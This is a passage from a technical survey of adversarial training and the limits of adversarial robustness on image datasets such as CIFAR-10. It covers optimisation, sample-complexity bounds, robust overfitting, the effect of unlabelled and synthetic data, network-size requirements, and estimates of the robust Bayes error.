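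It is also unclear why rearrangement would matter at this budget. Swapping the destinations of two images cannot shorten the total squared distance if the images are more than twice the perturbation length apart. For perturbations of length 0.5, that threshold is 1, and most pairs of CIFAR-10 images are much further apart. The gain may come from longer perturbations, which the penalty allows during training, or from sharing one attack network across all images.

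### Low loss and the choice of solution

Even with a perfect attack, the optimiser has to find a good minimum. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The paper proposes limiting how much each example contributes to the average gradient.

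A lower average loss does not always mean fewer errors on the attacked training set. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, compare a low-confidence model that classifies every example correctly with a confident one that gets an example wrong. Suppose there are 100 examples. The first model has a worst-case margin of 0.1 on each, so its average logistic loss is 0.64. The second has a margin of 3 on 99 examples and −1 on the last, so its average loss is 0.06. If no other model in the family has a lower loss, solving the min-max problem selects the second model despite its error.

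If a model can fit every training example, many parameter settings have a loss near zero, and the optimiser determines which one training finds. In the Gaussian classification problem, ordinary gradient descent on a separable training set gave the same linear classifier as training against an ℓ2 attacker. Faghri and colleagues showed that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, finds the linear classifier that tolerates the largest ℓ∞ perturbation of the training set, also without using an attack. These guarantees apply to the training examples, and there is no equivalent for deep nonlinear networks.

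### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

The main convergence proofs for nonlinear networks rely on the network being extremely wide. Each weight then needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, a regime called lazy training. With a convex loss, this makes the training problem nearly convex, and it remains so when training on worst-case attacks because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

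Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used this idea in two steps. They first proved that training brings the loss under the chosen attack close to the lowest worst-case loss available near the starting weights. They then proved that this lowest loss is close to zero if the network is wide enough. The second proof requires a width exponential in the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and even 2^3,072 has more than 900 digits.

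In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) reduced the required width to polynomial for ReLU networks and well-separated training examples. They did this mainly by showing that a network close to its starting weights can approximate a step function. Combining such functions gives a classifier that assigns the correct label throughout the neighbourhood of every training example.

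This construction also shows why the theorems imply little about test accuracy. A classifier can be constant around each of 50,000 training images and still be wrong, or easy to attack, on a new one. Mianjy and Arora's guarantee for the complete training procedure holds for any width and any starting weights, but it requires linearly separable data, for which a linear classifier would be enough.

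*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values remain vulnerable to a single gradient step. The step's length is on the order of 1/√d times the input's, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about 2%, ignoring constant factors. The result does not contradict the convergence proofs, because it fixes how far the weights can move, while those proofs let them move further when the attacked data are harder to fit.

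A robust network probably has to change its internal features substantially during training. A lazy-training theorem may explain why a wide network converges but not how it learns features (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

### Proofs that adversarial training learns robust features

Two groups have analysed training outside the lazy regime, but both assume that the data has a particular structure. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) assume that each input is a combination of a few features from a long list, plus noise. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network leaves each hidden unit with a main feature and a faint mixture of many others.

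The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest, and a unit has weight 1 on its main feature and 0.02 on every other. An input containing five of the other features, with random signs, typically changes the unit's response by about 0.04. But the small weights together form a vector of length 2, so a perturbation of length 0.5 along that vector changes the response by 1, enough to cancel the main feature.

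Adversarial training removes these mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network is robust to every perturbation of a size that defeats the normally trained network, even if training uses only a one-step attack. They also proved that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the lazy version of the same network cannot be robust to perturbations of this size, however they are trained. One-step training evidently avoids catastrophic overfitting on such data, so the model leaves out whatever causes it on images.

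Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with robust features, which are sparse but hard to perturb, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to perturb. Gradient descent on unaltered data learns mainly the non-robust features. Training on examples generated by gradient ascent makes the network learn more of the robust features and less of the non-robust ones. The data resemble the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, but this proof follows the training steps instead of assuming that they reach the minimum. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images showed the same tendency.

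Both results suggest that adversarial training can find robust solutions that ordinary training misses, but neither quantifies how robust a network could be on photographs.

### How much accuracy better optimisation has bought

Cevher's slides compare several attacks used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. BETA, from Robey and colleagues, targets each wrong class in turn. The number after each attack is its step count. The standard accuracies are from the end of training.

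| Training attack | Standard accuracy | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.43% | 41.56% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 | 83.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.42% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 | 86.67% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Replacing the one-step attack, FGSM, with ten-step PGD raises robust accuracy at the end of training from zero to 42.62%. The other gains are small. If training stops before FGSM's robustness collapses, its best result is within three points of PGD's best. Going from ten to twenty steps of BETA adds about one point of robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy by 3.6 points.

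The optimal-transport results suggest that a much better attack during training could still help, but nobody has shown such a gain on a leading model. For the networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study, AutoAttack usually finds only about one percentage point more errors than PGD. Unless far stronger attacks remain undiscovered, the inner search is already close to the worst case on such networks, and the remaining gap can account for only a small part of the best model's 26.29% robust error.

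## Limits set by data and model size

Most of the optimality proofs above assume unlimited training data, and many also let the model be any function. A CIFAR-10 network is trained on 50,000 labelled images and has a fixed number of parameters. Even if training solved the min-max problem exactly on those images, the network's robust error on new images could be far above the robust Bayes error.

### A Gaussian model in which robustness needs more data

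Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, two equally common Gaussian classes have means θ\* and −θ\*, and the d features are uncorrelated with standard deviation σ. The length of θ\* is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The standard deviation σ is larger, at a small constant times d^(1/4).

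A single example (x, y) is enough for high standard accuracy. The learner uses yx, which is θ\* plus noise, as the weight vector of a linear classifier. On a new example of class +1, the score has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of about σ²√d. Their ratio, √d/σ², stays the same as d grows. If the constant in σ is small enough, the error is less than 1%.

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, most of each weight is noise, which the attacker can exploit as easily as the signal. If d = 3,072, every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1, σ = 4.8 and ε = 0.5, the average score is about 3,100, but the attacker can lower it by about 6,000. Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n.

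| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The robust Bayes error is about four in a billion, so the errors in the first rows come almost entirely from a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets ε up to ¼, the averaging method reaches a robust error of at most 1% with on the order of ε²√d examples.

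They also proved that no other method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost ½.

1. Draw each entry of θ\* from a standard normal distribution and give the learner n examples.
2. Let m be the average of θ\* given those examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 come from a Gaussian with mean m, and new inputs of class −1 from one with mean −m and the same covariance.
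3. If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from the first class and add it to the second. Both classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier is wrong half the time.
4. Each entry of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore fits the budget when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d), and σ² is of order √d.

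The attacker does not have to cancel the true means, only as much of them as the examples have revealed.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the upper and lower bounds on the number of training examples with explicit constants. At this dimension and a budget of ½, the upper bound is about 55 examples, but the lower bound is only 0.2, too low to rule out any sample size. Only the growth with √d is informative, and it gives no estimate of how many photographs a robust network needs.

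CIFAR-10 is also not Gaussian, and the type of data strongly affects how many examples a robust classifier needs. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example for any perturbation budget below 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer to networks greatly reduced the data they needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

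Schmidt and colleagues say the lower bound may not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than in the model or if the learning algorithm has built-in knowledge about images. Still, their CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set almost perfectly under attack but had a robust test accuracy of only 47%.

### Robust overfitting

This gap between training and test images grows during training. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy began to decline soon after the learning rate was first cut, at epoch 100. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

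| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES has the same problem. Its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% in their reproduction. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and they lowered peak robust accuracy.

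Choosing when to stop training by test accuracy would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and used those to choose. A ResNet-18 stopped this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the stopping point was chosen on the test set. Models trained to completion with penalties on the weights or with either of two forms of data augmentation all ended below 53.1%. Only extra images clearly beat early stopping, with a best robust accuracy of 59.8%.

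### Why unlabelled images help

A robust classifier must keep its predictions constant near typical inputs, and training on unlabelled images can help it do so. Carmon and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian model, using a procedure called self-training.

1. Train a classifier on the few labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples.
3. Average the newly labelled examples to obtain the final weights.

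The proof requires only about 58% of the labels from the second step to be correct. Wrong labels cancel some of the signal in the average, but at that rate a sixth of it remains, while the noise shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The direction of the final weights therefore approaches that of θ\*. This guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the supervised guarantee requires labelled ones, but the factor does not grow with the dimension.

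Two other papers from the same year reached similar conclusions about simple statistical models. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) finds that robust learning needs as many unlabelled examples as it would labelled ones, up to a constant factor. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) concludes that unlabelled data can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning.

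For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They labelled these images with an ordinary classifier, then used the TRADES loss to train a second network on them and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Under the strongest attack they tried, this network's robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Its standard accuracy was also about five points higher. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% standard accuracy and no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

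Extra training images can improve robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images plus the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

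The relevance of the images matters more. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the two classes and the rest are noise, self-training needs twice as many relevant examples, or four times as many examples in total. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the extra images still helped noticeably when half of them were random. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings in which images from a different source help more than images from the same source.

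### Why generated images help

The benefit of generated images is harder to explain than that of additional real ones. If a generator has learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, its output contains no new observations. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples applies to every algorithm, including one that fits a generator and then trains on its output. In the Gaussian model, generated data therefore cannot reduce the number of real samples needed below that bound.

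On photographs, synthetic images have nevertheless raised robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. One likely reason is that the generator's design and training carry assumptions about images that the classifier lacks, the kind of built-in knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues suggested. Another is that a classifier is less likely to overfit when it sees each image only once or a few times. The theory of irrelevant data also fits the finding, from the CIFAR-10 scaling law, that poor synthetic images limit the gain from adding more.

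### Standard accuracy lost through limited data

In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, standard and robust accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) argues that limited data can create a conflict that would not otherwise exist. This can happen in linear regression without noise.

Suppose the true weights are (0, 2, 2) and the three features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances 10, 1 and 1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 2. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 2), which has an expected squared error of 4 on new inputs. Now add a perturbed version of the input, (1, 1, 0), whose true label is also 2. The shortest vector that fits both is (1, 1, 2), and its expected squared error is 11. The added example is labeled correctly, but it nearly triples the error because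 the model splits the new weight equally between the first two features, and the first has a true weight of 0 and a high variance.

Unlabelled data can fix this. The ordinary model, (0, 0, 2), first labels a large set of new inputs. Among the weight vectors that fit both training points, the learner picks the one whose predictions are closest to those labels. This gives (0.18, 1.82, 2), with an error of 0.36. Because the true weights also fit both points, moving to the nearest vector that fits them, with distance measured by the predictions, always brings the model closer to the true weights. The error therefore cannot rise above the ordinary model's 4.

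The 2020 paper proves that robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, eliminates the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. Both accuracies rose in their experiment, which suggests that limited data cause part of the trade-off on photographs too.

### Whether adversarial training makes the best use of limited data

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved that adversarial training is nearly minimax optimal for sparse linear regression. There are p features and n < p training examples, and at most s of the true weights are nonzero. The features must also satisfy a standard condition that limits how strongly small groups of them can overlap. With an ℓ∞ training budget of

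$$5.46\,\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

adversarial training has a squared prediction error of order s·log p/n. Up to a logarithmic factor, no estimator can guarantee a faster rate for all weight vectors with s nonzero entries.

The budget is just large enough for adversarial training's lasso-like penalty to suppress chance correlations between features and noise.

Xie and Huo's optimality result applies to error on unperturbed inputs, not to robustness, and their perturbation budget shrinks towards zero as n grows. At a fixed budget, their bound on the error does not go to zero. The constants are also so large that, with nearly uncorrelated features, the guarantee improves on always predicting zero only when n is tens of thousands of times s·log p.

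A penalty on the weights can also matter when data are limited. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues derived the exact behaviour, for large problems, of linear classifiers adversarially trained with various penalty norms. When data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the perturbations grow. Adversarial training with an arbitrary penalty may therefore use a small dataset poorly.

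Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, do study the error under attack. They assume that the label is a function f of the input plus noise, and that f has a known degree of smoothness β. For β = 1, this means that f changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The attacker can move a new input by up to r. The lowest squared error that any method can guarantee under attack is of order

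$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

The first term is the error added by the attack, and the second is the usual error from learning from n examples. With one input dimension, β = 1 and 1,000 examples, the two are equal at r = 0.1. The attack changes the rate only when r is larger than this, because the first term then dominates.

Smoothness alone helps very little in high dimensions. For d = 3,072 and β = 1, the second term is 0.993 with 50,000 examples, and halving it would take 2^1,537 times as many examples. Learning from images must therefore rely on much more structure than smoothness.

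The estimator that Peng and Yang prove optimal divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the examples around each cell's centre, in a neighbourhood at least about as wide as the attack. They stress that a low average error is not enough under attack, because an estimator can be badly wrong at isolated points that random inputs almost never hit but an attacker can reach. Their estimator does not use adversarial training, and they leave open whether adversarial training achieves the same rate.

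Other known minimax results under adversarial attack, such as Dan and colleagues' result for Gaussian classification, also rely on different methods. Peng and Yang cite a 2021 result that ridge regression is optimal for Gaussian linear regression.

### Robust classification can require enormous networks

Model size may set a separate limit. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed for robustness on a training set with the size needed on new inputs. If inputs from different classes are at least 2γ apart and the attack budget is below γ/2, a ReLU network with about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can label all N training examples correctly under every attack within that budget.

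For new inputs, the required size can grow exponentially with the dimension. The proof places the data on a grid.

1. Let each of the first d − 1 coordinates take K evenly spaced values, with neighbouring values at least 2γ apart. Give every grid point an arbitrary label.
2. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for label +1 and slightly below ½ for label −1. Without an attack, a linear classifier that looks only at this coordinate is always right.
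3. A tiny perturbation sets the last coordinate to exactly ½. The network must then work out the label from the position on the grid, so it has to store K^(d−1) arbitrary labels.

With K = 5 and d = 11, there are almost ten million labels to store. A counting argument shows that, for some choice of labels, every network with fewer than about (1/(2γ))^((d−1)/6) parameters mislabels a constant share of the inputs under attack. For d = 3,072 and classes 2γ = 16/255 apart, this threshold is more than 10^600 parameters.

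The labels in this construction have no pattern, so the theorem shows that some well-separated datasets are impossibly hard, but not that CIFAR-10 is one of them. Li and colleagues also considered data on a k-dimensional surface, where k is much smaller than d. For such data, a network of size roughly exponential in k is enough, and some datasets need one that large. This result assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, whereas an attacker on CIFAR-10 can change pixels in any direction.

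Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, not the training algorithm, causes the drop in robust accuracy on new data. For ordinary training, *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives the related explanation that a network fits simple features first and neglects more complex robust ones.

Neither idea fully explains robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' network was the same size when its robust accuracy peaked as at the end of training, so its size did not prevent the better result. Extra images have also raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 by almost nine points without changing its size.

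### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a much smaller size requirement from a different measure of robustness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output changes with the input, measured here in the ℓ2 norm. They consider models with p parameters of moderate size and n training examples with noisy labels. If a model fits the labels more closely than the noise level, then with high probability

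$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the model fits. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with d, needs about n·d.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres. Under isoperimetry, the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. For random labels of +1 and −1, the idea is as follows.

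1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Because its values cluster, it can't output both +1 and −1 often. At least one of the two has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. The function therefore fits all n labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

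CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The leading models have roughly this many parameters, and robust accuracy does not seem to change sharply around that size. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust accuracy with 79 million parameters, about half of n·d, and 73.71% with 366 million, more than twice n·d. If n includes the 300 million synthetic images used to train the larger model, n·d is about 9 × 10¹¹, or 2,500 times that model's parameter count.

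The law cannot be used to convert any of these figures into a robust accuracy, because it relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke call the link between these and robust test error an open problem. The law also gives only a necessary condition for robustness. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, mentions an analysis of random-features models that remain non-robust however many parameters they have.

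The law is also hard to apply to photographs because the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is in the ℓ∞ norm and nobody knows what noise level to assume for the labels. The relevant dimension may also be far smaller than the number of pixel values. If it were 30, n·d would be only 1.5 million.

Bubeck and Sellke make a rough comparison between the law and experiments on MNIST, which they call highly speculative. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶.

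The law may also explain robust overfitting. A network that fits the noise in its labels must become less smooth unless it is very large. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping at the noise level avoids this, and they cite Rice and colleagues' results on early stopping as support. If this were the whole explanation, a large enough network should not overfit. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy, but at every width they tried, the final result was still significantly worse than the best one during training.

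The factor d in the law depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. Peter proved that the full law still holds under a weaker assumption, which allows more extreme values, as long as p is below about 61n, ignoring logarithms, or about 3 million parameters for CIFAR-10. For larger networks, the number of parameters proven necessary for a smooth fit falls from order n·d to order n√d, or about 2.8 million. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption altogether for bounded inputs, but its bound loses the factor d and requires only on the order of n parameters for a smooth fit, or about 50,000.

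## The highest robust accuracy that CIFAR-10 permits

Better losses, more data and larger networks can raise robust accuracy only as far as the robust Bayes error allows, and nobody knows that error for CIFAR-10. The distances between its images suggest that a classifier could be 100% accurate under attack, but the errors counted by the benchmark include some attacked images that people cannot recognise.

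### Counting the unavoidable mistakes

For two equally common classes, the robust Bayes error is ½(1 − D_ε). Bhagoji and colleagues proved this in 2019 using optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. D_ε is the smallest fraction of pairs that the attacker can't turn into the same image, among all ways of pairing inputs of one class with inputs of the other.

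For a finite set of images, this becomes a matching problem.

1. Link two images from different classes if they are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can then make them identical.
2. Choose as many links as possible without using any image twice. Each chosen link forces a separate mistake.
3. Divide the number of chosen links by the number of images. The result is the lowest possible robust error.

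The third step also needs a guarantee that no further mistakes are necessary, which the König–Egerváry theorem provides for two classes. It shows that the smallest set that includes at least one image from every conflicting pair has as many images as the largest matching has links. A classifier can label all the images outside that set correctly, because no two of them conflict.

Suppose class A consists of the points 0, 3 and 10 on a line, class B consists of 1.5, 4.5 and 20, and ε is 1. Three pairs are close enough to link: 0 with 1.5, 3 with 1.5, and 3 with 4.5. The largest matching uses the first and last of these, because linking 3 with 1.5 would rule out both. The attacker can move 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, and 3 and 4.5 to 3.75, so every classifier makes at least two mistakes on the six points. A classifier that answers A below 15 and B above it makes exactly two, at 1.5 and 4.5, so the robust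 Bayes error is 2/6, or 33.3%.

Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem also covers attacks that cannot be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels. Dohmatob generalised the lower bound further and noted that it is exact for distance-limited attacks if every pair of inputs has a midpoint. Images meet this condition when pixel values can vary continuously.

### Cats and horses

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images of cats and 2,000 of horses. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the lowest possible error was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the standard 8/255. They also trained a ResNet-18 against ℓ2 attacks. Its standard accuracy on these two classes was 97%, but training failed to converge at ℓ2 budgets above 1.5.

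The surrogate loss might be responsible for such failures, so the next step was to find the lowest possible cross-entropy. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, gave each image i a number qᵢ, the lowest probability that the model assigns to its correct label anywhere within the budget. If the attacker can move two images of different classes to the same point, their two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The lowest cross-entropy on n images is therefore

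$$\min_q\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i\qquad\text{with } q_i+q_j\le 1\text{ for linked images and } 0\le q_i\le 1$$

In the six-point example, the best values are ½ for the four linked points and 1 for the other two, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.46. The model with the lowest loss therefore has ties at four points. It makes only two mistakes if it breaks every tie in favour of the same class, but it could make more otherwise. Li and Telgarsky's two-point example had the same problem.

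For 5,000 cats and 5,000 horses, the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero up to an ℓ2 budget of about 4. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1 also reached a training loss of about zero, both with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, but its test loss was around 1 and its robust test accuracy was just above 50%. Training was optimal on the training images, so the shortfall at this budget came from a failure to generalise.

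On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the minimum is above zero at large budgets, which allows a closer comparison. At an ℓ2 budget of 4.6, the lowest possible training loss for two of its classes is 0.305, and adversarial training reached 0.349. Training on labels based on the optimal probabilities qᵢ lowered the loss to 0.326.

### All ten classes

With more than two classes, the lowest possible error depends on whether the attacker can make three or more images identical. Take three equally likely images from different classes, where the attacker can make any two identical. If the attacker can also make all three identical, no classifier is right more than a third of the time, so the lowest possible error is 66.7%. If the attacker can only make pairs identical, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time, and the lowest possible error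 is 50%.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, expressed the minimum error under attack as a linear programme. For every group of images that the attacker can perturb into the same image, the probabilities of the correct labels can add up to at most 1. The exact calculation is too slow for all of CIFAR-10, so they computed lower and upper bounds on the minimum error. At the budgets used in practice, the two bounds are nearly equal. Groups larger than pairs had little effect. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the training set contains about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the lower bound.

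On the 50,000 training images, the lowest possible error is zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2. The best certified models in the comparison had errors of 60% and 80%. These results also cover the standard ℓ∞ attack. Changing each of 3,072 values by at most 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

so an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can do everything the standard attacker can. Some classifier could therefore label every training image correctly under the standard attack.

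At larger budgets, networks fail even on the training images. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a WideResNet-28-10 on 1,000 images each of airplanes, birds and ships. Its training error was about 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error is close to zero. That is hardly better than random guessing, which would give 66.7%. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest tested. Removing the images that even the best classifier would get wrong made the result worse.

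A shortage of data cannot explain errors on the training images. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent a good solution or that the optimiser may fail to find one. This is less of a problem at the standard budget, where Schmidt and colleagues' network fitted the attacked training set almost perfectly.

### Distances between the classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measures the separation between classes as the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances.

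| Dataset | Twice the budget | Between training images | Between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value. The attacker can make two images identical only if they differ by at most 16 steps in every colour value.

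If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to r. After such a perturbation, an image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. Yang and colleagues also showed that the distances used by this rule change slowly around each image, so a smooth function can represent the classifier.

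Yang and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 has no inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness, and that current training methods cause the observed trade-off. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict this, because its normally distributed features make the classes overlap. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all produced large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and robust self-training.

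The rule is of little use for new images because it requires knowing every possible member of each class. A test image of a cat is at least 0.220 away from every training image of another class, but the nearest training image of a cat may be further away. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

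### What a sample of images can hide

Both the matching bounds and the distance measurements describe the images in the dataset, not the distribution they come from. In high dimensions, the minimum error can be very different for the two. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent normal values with variance 1, and a coin toss decides its label. Every classifier then has an error of 50%, even without an attacker. But two random images are typically about 78 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and among several thousand images hardly any pair is much closer. With a budget of 30, the matching would contain no links, so the computed minimum error would be zero.

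The matching method underestimates the robust Bayes error on average. A fixed classifier's robust error, averaged over random samples, equals its robust error on the distribution. The best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample, so the average minimum error cannot exceed the robust Bayes error. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST, at an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found a minimum error of 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class and 11.0% with the full training set. In tests on Gaussian data, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between the sample and the distribution was small in two dimensions and much larger in 100.

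Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect robustness is possible on the distribution. They argue that images from different classes may sometimes be close together, but so rarely that the test set contains no such pairs. A perfect classifier exists for the 10,000 images that RobustBench uses, but a learner that has not seen their labels may have no way to find it.

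### Estimates that put the ceiling below 100%

Other researchers have estimated an upper limit on robust accuracy by making assumptions about the inputs between the sampled images. One approach starts from the mistakes a classifier makes without an attack. If the classifier mislabels at least a share α of inputs, an attacker can also exploit every input within ε of a mislabelled one. The smallest possible share of inputs that are mislabelled or within ε of a mislabelled one limits the robust accuracy of every classifier with a standard error of at least α. Earlier limits of this kind were far above the robust accuracy of trained models.

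*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that those limits were too high because they ignored the labels. For example, suppose inputs come equally often from two normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, and the true label is the sign of the input. A classifier mislabels 5% of inputs without an attack, and an attack can move each input by up to 0.5. The earlier method assumes that the classifier is wrong only on inputs above 3.28, which are far from the other class and easy to label. The attack then raises the error to 10.9%. If the mistakes are instead in a band around zero, where the classes meet, the attack raises the error to about 14%.

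To rule out such implausible mistakes, Zhang and Evans defined the label uncertainty of an image as

$$1-(\text{share of people who choose the assigned label})+(\text{largest share for any other label})$$

If 60% of people call an image a cat, 30% call it a dog and its label is "cat", its uncertainty is 0.7. A value above 1 means that people chose another label more often than the assigned one. In CIFAR-10H, which provides labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 test image, the images that leading models misclassify tend to have high uncertainty. Requiring every classifier's errors to have high uncertainty gave a much lower ceiling on robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget than the earlier method did.

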